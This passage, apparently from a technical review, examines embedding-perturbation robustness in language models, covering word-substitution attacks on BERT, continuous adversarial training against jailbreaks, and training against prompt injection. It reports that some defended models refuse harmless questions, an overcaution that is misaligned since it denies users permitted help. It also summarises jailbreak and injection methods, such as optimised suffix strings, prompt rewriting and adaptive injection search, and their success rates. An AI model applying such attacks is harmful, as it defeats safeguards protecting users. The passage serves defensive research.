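| Adversarial synonyms (A2T) | 56.1% | 59.5% | 83.6% | 92.6% |
| Adversarial words proposed by BERT | 56.1% | 52.6% | 84.6% | 92.6% |
| Embedding perturbations that raise the loss | 60.5% | 66.2% | 86.6% | 93.8% |
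| Embedding perturbations that change the output | 61.5% | 71.4% | 86.5% | 93.2% |

Fine-tuning with loss-raising embedding perturbations barely improved the model's resistance to attack on MR and made it easier to attack on IMDB. The method's main advantage was speed, as it took 158 minutes on IMDB, compared with about 1,500 to 1,600 minutes for the methods that searched for adversarial words.

One of the four attacks, also called A2T, is an exception to the averages. It chooses which word to replace by the size of the loss gradient at the word's embedding. Training on loss-raising perturbations cut its success rate from 33.8% to 20.9% on MR, the lowest of all eight models, and from 59.5% to 43.0% on IMDB. The same training raised the success rate of TextFooler, which chooses words by deleting them and measuring how the score changes, from 82.1% to 87.8% on MR and from 80.6% to 94.7% on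 IMDB. Embedding training may have made the gradient a worse guide to the important words without making those words matter less. That would resemble gradient masking, though the results don't prove it.

The perturbations in this comparison were also tiny. Altinisik and colleagues limited their norm to 0.003, a fiftieth of the smallest radius that Zhu and colleagues used in training on RTE, CoLA and MRPC. The result is good evidence that training in a very small neighbourhood doesn't protect against word substitution, but it doesn't show whether training in a larger one would.

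Li and colleagues had studied larger neighbourhoods a year earlier. They placed the same limits on every attack, including a minimum similarity in meaning to the original text and a maximum number of queries to the model. On a four-topic news task, ordinary BERT classified 94.5% of unmodified texts correctly, but only 19.1% under the TextFooler attack. Standard adversarial training on embeddings raised accuracy under attack to 24.8%, while adding adversarial texts to the training data raised it to 38.6%.

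On the news task, FreeLB++, which uses a longer search and a larger ball, improved accuracy by 0.6% on unmodified texts and by 13.6% under TextFooler over the best earlier defence. Altinisik and colleagues cite the FreeLB++ work as showing that this kind of training works better with no limit on the perturbation.

This fits the geometry, since a larger ball is more likely to reach the embeddings of other words. It also suggests that ΔL_max at a small radius would be a poor way to choose a model for its resistance to word substitution, because a model trained with a large radius might resist word attacks better without having the smallest ΔL_max close to X. But the two papers also used different tasks and different limits on the attackers, so we can't attribute their disagreement to the radius alone.

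### Continuous adversarial training of chatbots

For chatbot models, the main concern is usually harmful answers rather than wrong labels. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model comply with a harmful request it would normally refuse. Searching for jailbreaks during training takes a lot of computation, so several groups search over embeddings instead, an approach called continuous adversarial training.

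The search resembles the one for ΔL_max, but it has a target. For a harmful request x with a harmful answer y, it looks for the perturbation that makes y most likely:

max over ‖δ_i‖ ≤ ε for every token i of log p(y | X + δ)

Training then raises the probability of a safe answer relative to y at the perturbed embeddings. A separate loss on ordinary questions is meant to keep the model useful.

#### A theory based on in-context learning

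In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) try to explain why this helps against real prompts. They replace the language model with one simple enough to analyse, which has an embedding matrix W followed by one attention layer without a softmax. Its input is a list of N solved examples, each a vector x_i with a number y_i, followed by a new vector whose number it must predict. The numbers in each list follow a linear rule that the model must infer from the examples.

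During training, an adversary shifts the embedding of every example by up to ε. During testing, another adversary shifts the last M input vectors by up to ρ before the model multiplies them by W. This stands in for a jailbreak that adds text to the end of a prompt. Fu and Wang prove that the error under this attack is at most of the order of

(1 + Mρ²/N²) × (σ_1⁴ + … + σ_d⁴) / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) + a constant

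Here σ_1 to σ_d are the singular values of the trained W, the factors by which it stretches vectors in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. For a given W, a larger training radius ε makes the bound smaller.

In this simple model, the bound holds for any ρ, so protection can extend to attacked inputs outside the neighbourhood used in training. Replacing one token with another moves its one-hot vector by √2, a distance the theory allows.

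The inference from this bound to chatbots is much weaker. The proof starts from specially chosen weights, replaces the adversarial loss with a simpler expression that is never smaller, and assumes that the embeddings have no more dimensions than the inputs. The bound could also fall without the actual error falling. Because training also determines W, its singular values may change with ε and offset the gain.

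The size of the effect is another problem. In experiments with real models, Fu and Wang use a radius of 0.05 per token, so ε⁴ is 0.00000625. If the smallest singular value, σ_min, were 1, this would lower the first term of the bound by less than 0.001%. The comparison is rough because the formula leaves out constant factors, but the radius has a large effect only if σ_min is also very small.

#### Results on six models

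Fu and Wang applied continuous adversarial training to six models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, all from 2023 or 2024, and tested them on 100 harmful requests. The table shows results before and after training for two of their six attacks. One attack adds an optimised string of tokens to the request, and the other has a second language model rewrite the request. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge model preferred the answer to that of an older reference model, adjusted for length:

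| Model | Success of added string | Success of rewriting | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6% → 12.6% | 64.4% → 7.8% | 76.9% → 36.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6% → 7.4% | 56.0% → 12.2% | 91.0% → 15.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0% → 23.6% | 24.2% → 13.4% | 86.7% → 67.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2% → 3.4% | 41.8% → 5.0% | 86.0% → 45.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2% → 20.6% | 46.2% → 15.2% | 91.1% → 77.1% |
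| Gemma-2B | 41.8% → 18.0% | 21.0% → 4.4% | 64.0% → 41.8% |

The success rate fell in 35 of the 36 combinations of six models and six attacks. This is much better evidence that robustness transfers from embeddings to text than the BERT studies provide. The rewriting attack is especially informative because a rewritten prompt can have a different length and share few words with the original, so no ball around the original contains it.

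That makes it unlikely that resistance to small perturbations alone made the models safer. The training also makes safe answers to harmful requests more likely, and this effect may carry over to new wordings. The large drops in win rate suggest that the training changed the models' behaviour well beyond harmful requests. A low ΔL_max on a set of harmful prompts would not distinguish a model that refuses only harmful requests from one that also refuses harmless ones.

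The experiments don't test the theorem's main prediction either, because they all use a radius of 0.05. They test a second idea drawn from the bound, making the singular values of the embedding matrix more equal by penalizing their variance. With this penalty, the win rate rose from 36.7% to 65.1% for Vicuna and from 15.8% to 29.1% for Mistral, though attacks succeeded slightly more often in most cases. For Llama-3.1, the win rate fell from 45.7% to 29.7%.

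The penalty may not have caused the improvements. Fu and Wang gave the adversarial loss a weight of 0.5 in the original method but only 0.1 in their version, and the lower weight alone could preserve usefulness. They also found that raising the strength of the penalty from 0.2 to 1.0 made little difference. They attribute this to the optimiser, but it could also mean that the penalty has little effect. A run with the lower weight and no penalty would show whether the penalty contributed to the improvements.

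#### Giving more weight to the hardest examples

Continuous adversarial training normally averages the loss over all harmful requests, so a few very vulnerable ones can get lost, just as they do in a median of ΔL_max. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, change the average and leave the perturbation search as it is. Their method, WARDEN, minimises the worst weighted average over all weightings that stay close to equal weights, with the KL divergence as the measure of closeness. The result depends on

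τ × ln(average of e^(L/τ))

where L is the adversarial loss on one example and τ controls how strongly the hardest examples dominate. Each example gets a weight proportional to e^(L/τ). For two examples with losses of 1 and 3, τ = 2 gives them 27% and 73% of the weight, and the expression equals 2.24 instead of the plain average of 2. With τ = 20, the weights are almost equal. WARDEN adjusts τ during training.

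Zhang and colleagues tested WARDEN on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using 40 harmful requests and four kinds of attack. WARDEN helped most where the original method had left many weaknesses. With a form of continuous training that uses no ordinary questions, average attack success fell from 44.1% to 20.6% for Mistral-7B and from 22.6% to 12.1% for Zephyr-7B. The gains were small where the original method already did well, and some, such as a fall from 1.25% to 0% on Zephyr-7B, are too small to mean much with 40 requests.

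One Llama-3-8B version withstood every attack but scored only 65% on a test of 40 harmless questions. This again suggests that attack success falls partly because models refuse too much. The same reweighting could summarise ΔL_max over a set of texts with a value between the mean and the maximum, though it would still describe only perturbations inside the ball.

### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or other material that a model reads while working for someone else. To reduce the computation needed to train models against such attacks, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, tried perturbing embeddings instead of searching for adversarial text.

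Chen and colleagues inserted ten extra embedding vectors into the injected instruction rather than using a ball around the prompt. The vectors started as the embeddings of common words such as "the" and "and". They adjusted these vectors by gradient search for five or ten steps to make the model more likely to obey the injection, then trained the model to ignore it. With Llama-3.1-8B, they tried three positions for the vectors. The baseline was trained with the same loss on fixed, hand-written injections.

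| Training | Success of fixed injections | Score on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1% | 46.5% |
| Fixed text injections | 1.8% | 46.7% |
| Vectors spread through the injection, 5 / 10 steps | 7.0% / 4.4% | 45.3% / 40.4% |
| Vectors between sentences, 5 / 10 steps | 3.3% / 2.2% | 45.2% / 25.9% |
| Vectors at the end, 5 / 10 steps | 4.4% / 2.2% | 46.7% / 38.9% |

None of the six versions beat the baseline on security, and all three ten-step versions lost knowledge, so Chen and colleagues used text for the rest of their work. This is consistent with the results on jailbreaks, where the comparison was with models that had received no adversarial training. Compared with the undefended model, the embedding versions also reduced attack success, from 98.1% to 7.0% or less.

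The search took few steps and covered little distance. The optimiser, a form of Adam with a learning rate of 0.0005, moves each entry by roughly that amount per step, so ten steps change an entry by about 0.005. The vectors probably stayed close to the common words they started from. A longer search might have produced a stronger adversary, though more steps had already lowered the knowledge scores.

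The security comparison also depends on an easy test. The attacks in the table follow six fixed patterns, much like those used to train the baseline. The same baseline failed on 89.1% of tasks against an attacker that could try up to 800 injections per task and learn from the results. Chen and colleagues then trained with the baseline's loss on injections from a text search, which tried 240 candidates per example. This reduced the failure rate to 29.2%, and their new loss lowered it to 12.3%.

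On the fixed injections, however, the model trained with text search and the baseline's loss function scored 2.3%, slightly worse than the baseline's 1.8% and about the same as the best embedding versions. Judged by that test alone, text search would also have looked like a failure. We therefore can't tell from these scores whether the embedding versions would have withstood an adaptive attacker. Their loss of knowledge is a stronger argument against them, since the model trained with text search still scored 46.2% on MMLU-Pro.

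## What the measure says about generalisation

Zhu and colleagues were more interested in accuracy on ordinary text than in attackers. They note that adversarial training often lowers an image classifier's accuracy on clean images, by as much as 15% on one large benchmark, but tends to raise a language model's accuracy on clean text. To explain this, they point out that FreeLB models have a smaller maximum loss increase, and they cite a theorem that links robustness to a small generalisation gap, the difference between a model's loss on new data and on its training data.

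The theorem gives almost no information about models with thousands of input dimensions, and three models per task are too few to establish a correlation. Better evidence comes from training methods that make a model less sensitive to changes in its embeddings. Some of these methods improve accuracy, though the lower sensitivity may not be the reason.

### Xu and Mannor's bound

The theorem comes from Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*. Divide the set of all possible labelled examples into K cells before looking at the training data. A learning algorithm is robust in their sense if, for every training example and any other example in the same cell, the trained model's losses differ by at most R. (They write ε(s) for R, but ε is already the radius.) With probability at least 1 − q,

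|expected loss − training loss| ≤ R + M √((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/q)) / n)

Here n is the number of training examples and M is the largest possible loss. R accounts for differences within a cell, and the second term accounts for any mismatch between the share of training examples in a cell and the probability that a new example falls there.

A classifier with a wide margin can have a small R. Suppose every input within distance γ of a training example gets the same predicted label as that example. If no cell is wider than γ and each contains only one correct label, the model is either right on every input in a cell or wrong on every input in it. R is then 0 for the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

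The bound is hard to use because K, the number of cells, is too large. With the 2,490 training examples of RTE and a loss between 0 and 1, the second term reaches 1 at about 1,800 cells, which makes the bound useless. Halving the ranges of only 11 embedding entries gives 2,048 cells. A 20-token text in the larger RoBERTa has 20,480 entries, and halving all their ranges gives 2^20,480, or about 10^6,165 cells, each still half as wide as the whole range in every dimension. Bringing the second term down to 0.1 would require about 139 training examples per cell.

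Counting only real texts still leaves K far too large. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 texts of 20 tokens, so giving each pair of text and label its own cell requires at least that many cells. R is then 0 for any model, even one that has only memorised its training data.

Cross-entropy also has no maximum, so the bound requires a cap on the loss. Xu and Mannor also prove that a weaker form of robustness is necessary and sufficient for generalisation. That result describes what happens as the training set grows without limit, so it gives no figure for a dataset the size of RTE.

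### Counting only occupied cells

Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds*, greatly reduced the dependence on K. Let T be the number of cells that contain at least one training example, and ζ the largest loss of the trained model. With probability at least 1 − q,

expected loss ≤ training loss + R + ζ × [(√2 + 1) √(T ln(2K/q) / n) + 2T ln(2K/q) / n]

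K now appears only inside a logarithm, and T cannot exceed the number of training examples. In the paper's tests on image datasets, T was far smaller than K.

The bound can still be useless. Pixel values were scaled to between 0 and 1 and divided into cells of width 0.1, so a 28 × 28 image of a handwritten digit can fall in any of 10^784 cells. With 60,000 training images and q = 0.05, the added term is below 1 only if all the images lie in three cells or fewer. If the range of each of the 20,480 embedding entries is split in half, the term is about 17 even when all 2,490 RTE examples share one cell.

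Larger cells reduce K but increase R. Kawaguchi and colleagues also projected the images onto three random dimensions, which left 100 cells, fewer than 30 of them occupied. With 30 occupied cells, the added term is only about 0.16 (the older formula gives 0.05, so the new one isn't always tighter). But cells this large are likely to mix images that the model classifies correctly with images that it gets wrong, and under the 0–1 loss, a single cell containing both makes R equal to 1.

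In *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization*, Than, Phan and Vu (2024) show that this problem affects even the best possible classifier when the classes overlap. They replace the single R with an average over the occupied cells, weighted by the number of training examples in each. One version uses the largest loss difference in each cell, and another uses the average difference.

They tested both bounds on 20 image classifiers with error rates between 16% and 30%, using 10,000 cells. The worst-case bounds on the error rate lay between 1.33 and 1.53, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. The average-case bounds lay between 0.55 and 0.92, which is below 1 but well above the actual error rates. Estimating them took 50,000 labelled validation images, which could be used to compute the error rate directly.

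ΔL_max measures the largest loss increase near an input, which is a problem when using it to predict generalisation. New examples aren't chosen to lie in the direction that increases the loss most, so a model can have a large ΔL_max at many inputs and still do well on new data.

### Where the theorem and the measure differ

The theorem compares a training example with new examples in the same cell. ΔL_max compares a development example with perturbed copies of itself. Suppose a training text S and a new text X have the same label and lie within ε of each other. A measurement around the training text gives

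L(X) ≤ L(S) + ΔL_max(S, ε)

which limits the loss on the new text. A measurement around the new text, as in Zhu and colleagues' comparison, gives only

L(S) ≤ L(X) + ΔL_max(X, ε)

This limits the training loss and puts no limit on the loss at X.

Measuring around training texts would correct the direction, but the measure would still cover no new examples if the neighbourhood contained no other real text. Zhu and colleagues also kept only the development texts that all three models classify correctly, so their comparison leaves out the errors, on which generalisation depends heavily.

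Zhu and colleagues cite a second theorem, by Sokolic and colleagues, under which a method that is invariant to T transformations may have a generalisation error up to √T times smaller. They treat FreeLB's several norm limits as the transformations, so with three ascent steps the error could be at most about 1.7 times smaller. But the limits define nested balls around the embedding. A model that resists every perturbation in the largest ball also resists those in the smaller ones, so it's unclear why the limits should count separately.

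### Agreement with development scores

Zhu and colleagues call their robustness results consistent with the models' development-set scores. Each task has three pairs of models to check. In the table, a pair agrees if the model with the smaller median loss increase also has the higher score. The last column replaces the loss increase with the estimated fall in the logit margin, which depends less on confidence.

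| Task | Ordinary | PGD | FreeLB | Pairs that agree, loss increase | Pairs that agree, margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 86.69 | 87.41 | 89.21 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| CoLA | 69.91 | 70.84 | 71.40 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| MRPC | 91.67 | 91.17 | 91.17 | 0 of 3, one tie | 0 of 3, one tie |

Ranking the models from smallest to largest loss increase matches their ranking from best to worst score only on RTE. On CoLA, the PGD model scores higher than the ordinary model although its median loss increase is 21 times as large. On MRPC, the ordinary model has both the largest increase and the best score. Ranking by margin instead removes the conflict on CoLA, which suggests that the PGD model's low confidence caused it, but on RTE the PGD and FreeLB margins are almost too close to rank.

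The result on MRPC may be due to the choice of runs. The 0.5-point lead amounts to two texts out of 408. Over five runs per method, the median score was 90.69 for ordinary fine-tuning and 91.42 for FreeLB, the reverse of the order in the table. The ordinarily fine-tuned models in the robustness comparison scored above their method's median on all three tasks, by 1.0 to 2.3 points. Measuring ΔL_max for all five runs of each method would have shown whether the more robust runs also scored higher.

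Even if the three models fell in the expected order, that would be weak evidence, because scores unrelated to robustness would produce the same order one time in six. Detecting a true correlation of 0.5 with 80% probability takes about 29 models. The models would also need to differ in more than the training method, because a method can improve robustness and accuracy for separate reasons.

### Training for smoothness with JacHess

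One can also make models smoother and see whether they generalise better. Jukić and Šnajder (2025) did this in *From Robustness to Improved Generalization and Calibration in Pre-trained Language Models* with a training method called JacHess, which penalises the norms of the Jacobian and the Hessian with respect to the token embeddings. The penalty applies to the internal representations at every layer, and random projections keep the computation manageable.

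JacHess can compute its penalty on the training texts or on a separate set of unlabelled texts. With the separate set, training alternates between reducing the ordinary loss on labelled texts and reducing the penalty on 1,000 unlabelled ones. Jukić and Šnajder fine-tuned OPT and Llama 2 models on eight GLUE tasks, with at most 10,000 training examples per task and five runs per setting.

They compared JacHess with several alternatives. An older method penalises only the Jacobian of the final logits. Task-adaptive pre-training (TAPT) uses unlabelled texts for further language-model training and has no smoothness penalty. These are the average development scores, multiplied by 100:

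| Model | Ordinary | Logit Jacobian, training texts | TAPT | JacHess, training texts | JacHess, unlabelled texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 69.4 | 69.7 | 72.2 | 72.4 | 73.9 |
| OPT-1.3B | 82.6 | 82.4 | 84.0 | 83.8 | 84.6 |
| OPT-6.7B | 84.4 | 84.6 | 85.8 | 85.2 | 87.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 86.8 | 85.2 | 87.5 | 87.6 | 89.5 |

JacHess with unlabelled texts gained 2.0 to 4.5 points over ordinary fine-tuning. The extra text can't account for the whole gain, because TAPT also used unlabelled text and gained less. With training texts alone, JacHess gained 0.8 to 3.0 points, about the same as TAPT.

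Of the methods in the table, the logit penalty comes closest to targeting ΔL_max directly, because it limits how much the output changes near a text. It changed the average score by at most 0.3 points on the OPT models and lowered it by 1.6 points on Llama 2. So the benefit of JacHess seems to come from smoothing the internal layers or from the Hessian term, and ΔL_max measures neither separately.

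Jukić and Šnajder also tested robustness by adding random noise to Llama 2's embeddings, and JacHess kept its lead in accuracy as the noise grew. In a second test, they replaced up to 20% of the tokens with a marker for an unknown word. At 20%, JacHess with unlabelled texts scored 82.9 on Llama 2 and ordinary fine-tuning scored 78.6, a lead of 4.3 points, up from 2.7 without replacements. On OPT-6.7B, the lead was 2.6 points with or without the replacements, so JacHess lost as much accuracy as ordinary fine-tuning did.

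The results for the logit penalty on unlabelled texts show more clearly that a model can become more robust without generalising better. With the penalty, Llama 2 scored 0.5 points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning on clean text, but 1.8 points higher at 20% replacement.

More smoothing isn't always better. JacHess estimates the Hessian norm for a sample of each layer's output dimensions. Raising the sample from 10 dimensions to 50 lowered Llama 2's average score from 89.5 to 88.0, and Jukić and Šnajder suspect that this smoothed the model too much. If they are right, the model with the smallest ΔL_max does not necessarily generalise best.

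JacHess also improved calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Because the loss increase depends strongly on confidence, this makes it harder to predict the method's effect on ΔL_max, which the JacHess paper didn't measure.

### Random noise in place of a search

Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, tested whether training needs an adversarial search at all. Their method, R3F, adds random noise z to the embeddings and trains on

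loss + λ × [KL(p ‖ p_z) + KL(p_z ‖ p)]

where p and p_z are the output probabilities without and with the noise, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. SMART uses the same penalty but searches for the perturbation that makes it largest. R3F needs two forward passes and one backward pass per update, whereas three-step FreeLB needs three of each.

On RoBERTa-large, Aghajanyan and colleagues found that R3F, which does not search for the largest loss increase, matched or beat SMART and FreeLB on many GLUE tasks. The comparison with FreeLB is slightly biased towards R3F. On CoLA, they compared R3F's best of ten runs, 71.2, with FreeLB's published median of five runs, 71.1. R3F's own median was 70.6, still very close to FreeLB's.

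This may look like evidence that robustness doesn't matter, since random noise finds so little of the worst case. For this penalty, however, the two are closely related. With two labels, a small perturbation δ gives

KL(p ‖ p_δ) ≈ ½ p₁(1 − p₁)(∇m · δ)²

where p₁ is the probability of the correct label and ∇m is the gradient of the logit margin. The largest value within a Euclidean radius σ is ½ p₁(1 − p₁)σ²‖∇m‖². If δ is instead random noise with standard deviation σ in every entry, the average is exactly the same. The noise has a much larger norm, about 143σ for a 20-token text, and this compensates for its random direction. To this approximation, R3F also trains the model to resist the worst small perturbation. Its success suggests that training can do without the search, but it doesn't rule out robustness as the cause.

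Aghajanyan and colleagues offer a different explanation, that ordinary fine-tuning destroys general knowledge in the model's internal representations. They call this representational collapse. To test for it, they fine-tuned RoBERTa on film reviews, froze it, and trained only a new linear output layer for each of six other tasks. R3F or a variant of it did best on all six, ahead of SMART and ordinary fine-tuning.

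If preserving representations is what helps, a method should be able to do it without perturbing inputs. Razdaibiedina, Khetan and colleagues (2022), in *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse*, built such a method, REPINA. It penalises changes to the representations that a small network cannot undo. They compared it with other methods on BERT-large, using seven GLUE tasks and cutting the training sets of the three largest to 10,000 examples. Averaging their published scores gives these gains over a well-tuned version of ordinary fine-tuning:

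| Method | What it does | Average gain, points |
|---|---|---|
| R3F | penalises output changes under embedding noise | 0.3 |
| Weight consolidation | keeps weights near their pre-trained values | 0.9 |
| Noise augmentation | trains on noisy embeddings with the original label | 1.4 |
| REPINA | preserves the pre-trained representations | 2.1 |

REPINA and weight consolidation never perturb an embedding, yet both improved results more than R3F did. General regularisation, meaning anything that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely, can therefore produce gains of this size without targeting robustness. The comparison isn't final, because REPINA's developers ran it and used the same learning rate for every method. They also left out failed runs, which could hide a benefit if R3F makes training more stable.

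The BERT experiments of Altinisik and colleagues gave a similar result. Embedding perturbations raised accuracy on short film reviews by about one percentage point but barely improved resistance to word substitution. Robustness may contribute to some of the gains, but none of these experiments isolates its effect. Doing so would require comparing models with equal clean loss but different ΔL_max to see whether the more robust ones do better on new data.

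### Rewriting an embedding change as a weight change

A related idea is that a model generalises well if its training loss stays low when its weights change slightly. The usual measure is called sharpness:

sharpness(w, ρ) = max over ‖u‖ ≤ ρ of L_train(w + u) − L_train(w)

It has the same form as ΔL_max, except that u perturbs the weights w and L_train is the average loss over many training examples.

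For a single text, the two measures partly coincide. The embedding matrix is X = VZ, so adding a matrix U to the embedding table V gives

(V + U)Z = X + UZ

If no token occurs twice in the text, we can set U's column for each token to the matching column of δ and every other column to zero. Then UZ = δ and ‖U‖ = ‖δ‖, so ΔL_max is the largest loss increase from a change of the same norm to the embedding table. If a token repeats, a change to the table shifts every copy equally, so this equality no longer holds.

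A similar step works for a weight matrix W that multiplies a single embedding x:

W(x + δ) = (W + U)x, with U = Wδxᵀ / ‖x‖²

If W = 3, x = 2 and δ = 0.1, then U = 0.15, since 3 × 2.1 = 3.15 × 2. Both changes are 5%. In general, the relative change in W never needs to be larger than the relative change in x, if the size of a matrix is the largest factor by which it stretches a vector. With several tokens, the same U has to work for all of them, and it may need to be large if two embeddings are nearly parallel.

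The link between sharpness and ΔL_max is much weaker for a whole dataset. If a change to the embedding table raises the loss by 1 on one of 2,490 training texts and doesn't affect the others, the average loss rises by 0.0004. A model can therefore have low sharpness and a large ΔL_max on some texts. The reverse is also possible, because sharpness includes changes to all the later layers.

### Loss basins in large models

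Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, measured how far the weights of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters can move before performance falls on tests of general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety. When they moved the weights in random directions, the scores hardly changed within a region, or basin, and collapsed outside it. For Qwen2.5-7B on the safety test, they established with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions leave the score unchanged when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01. Larger models had wider basins.

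In the worst direction, every ability collapsed at the smallest distance tested. This resembles the difference between random and worst-case perturbations of embeddings, but with far more dimensions. Noise of 0.01 in each of 7 billion weights has a total norm of about 840, and a worst-case perturbation of the same norm could lie entirely in one damaging direction.

Chen and colleagues use a similar rewriting to connect fragile weights with fragile inputs. They argue that any change in an embedding layer's output caused by changing its weights could also be caused by changing its input, and that this explains why jailbreaks work. The algebra is sound, but the new input is a list of real numbers instead of a one-hot vector, so the change needn't be small and the new input needn't correspond to any text. Their worst-case search also changes other layers, so it doesn't show that the embedding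 layer is fragile by itself.

The flat basins also depend on scoring each answer as right or wrong. Chen and colleagues note that the landscape is smooth when they use likelihoods instead, so the loss can rise inside a basin without changing any score. They also prove that a large basin guarantees some robustness to input changes, but only for a specially constructed smoothed model. The proof gives no value of ΔL_max for the original model.

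### Sharpness as a predictor

Researchers have tested sharpness on far more models than they have tested ΔL_max on. Early results on small image datasets were encouraging, but sharpness, like an absolute radius, depends on scale. In many networks, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 changes the sharpness but leaves every output the same. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) handles this by combining sharpness with the norm of the weights, since a rescaling that lowers one often raises the other.

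In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) used adaptive sharpness, which scales the change allowed in each weight to that weight's size. They computed it with Auto-PGD and found that 20 steps were typically enough. They compared it with test error using Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of model pairs that have the same order on both measures minus the share that have opposite orders.

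The correlation between sharpness and generalisation was at most 0.04 for BERT models fine-tuned on MNLI, and close to zero or negative for 56 image transformers. Sharpness was more closely related to training settings such as the learning rate, which can help or hurt generalisation depending on the task. In several cases, sharper models did better on data unlike the training data.

Like ΔL_max, sharpness shrinks towards zero as a model becomes more confident, so Andriushchenko and colleagues also tried dividing the logits by their standard deviation across labels. This correction doesn't work for ΔL_max on RTE, CoLA or MRPC because these tasks have only two labels. The division turns every logit margin into 2 or −2, so the loss increase is 0 if the answer stays correct and 2 if it becomes wrong.

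Newer results are mixed. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports that ordinary sharpness is unreliable for GPT-2 too. With AdamW, a common optimiser, sharpness correlated strongly and negatively with the generalisation gap, so sharper models tended to have smaller gaps. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) introduces a measure of how unevenly the Hessian's eigenvalues are spread. This measure correlated strongly with the gap for 56 image transformers and 72 fine-tuned versions of CLIP, where other measures did not. Some property of the loss surface may therefore predict generalisation even though the largest loss increase does not, but these two tests used only images.

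Training for low sharpness has also had mixed results. Jukić and Šnajder tested sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights in flat regions. It raised the average GLUE score by 2.1 points on OPT-125M, 1.2 on OPT-1.3B and 0.1 on Llama 2, but lowered it by 0.4 on OPT-6.7B. *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers have barely examined the link between sharpness and generalisation for LoRA, a popular method that fine-tunes only small added matrices.

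None of this directly refutes ΔL_max as a predictor of generalisation, because ΔL_max measures the effect of a different perturbation on individual texts. A comparable test would need perhaps 70 fine-tuned models with varied learning rates, training lengths and regularisation. Running 2,000 steps on each of the 1,432 texts for every model would take about 200 million forward-backward passes, or 23 days on a GPU that processes 100 texts per second. Comparing how strongly ΔL_max and the clean loss alone correlate with generalisation would show whether the search adds any information.
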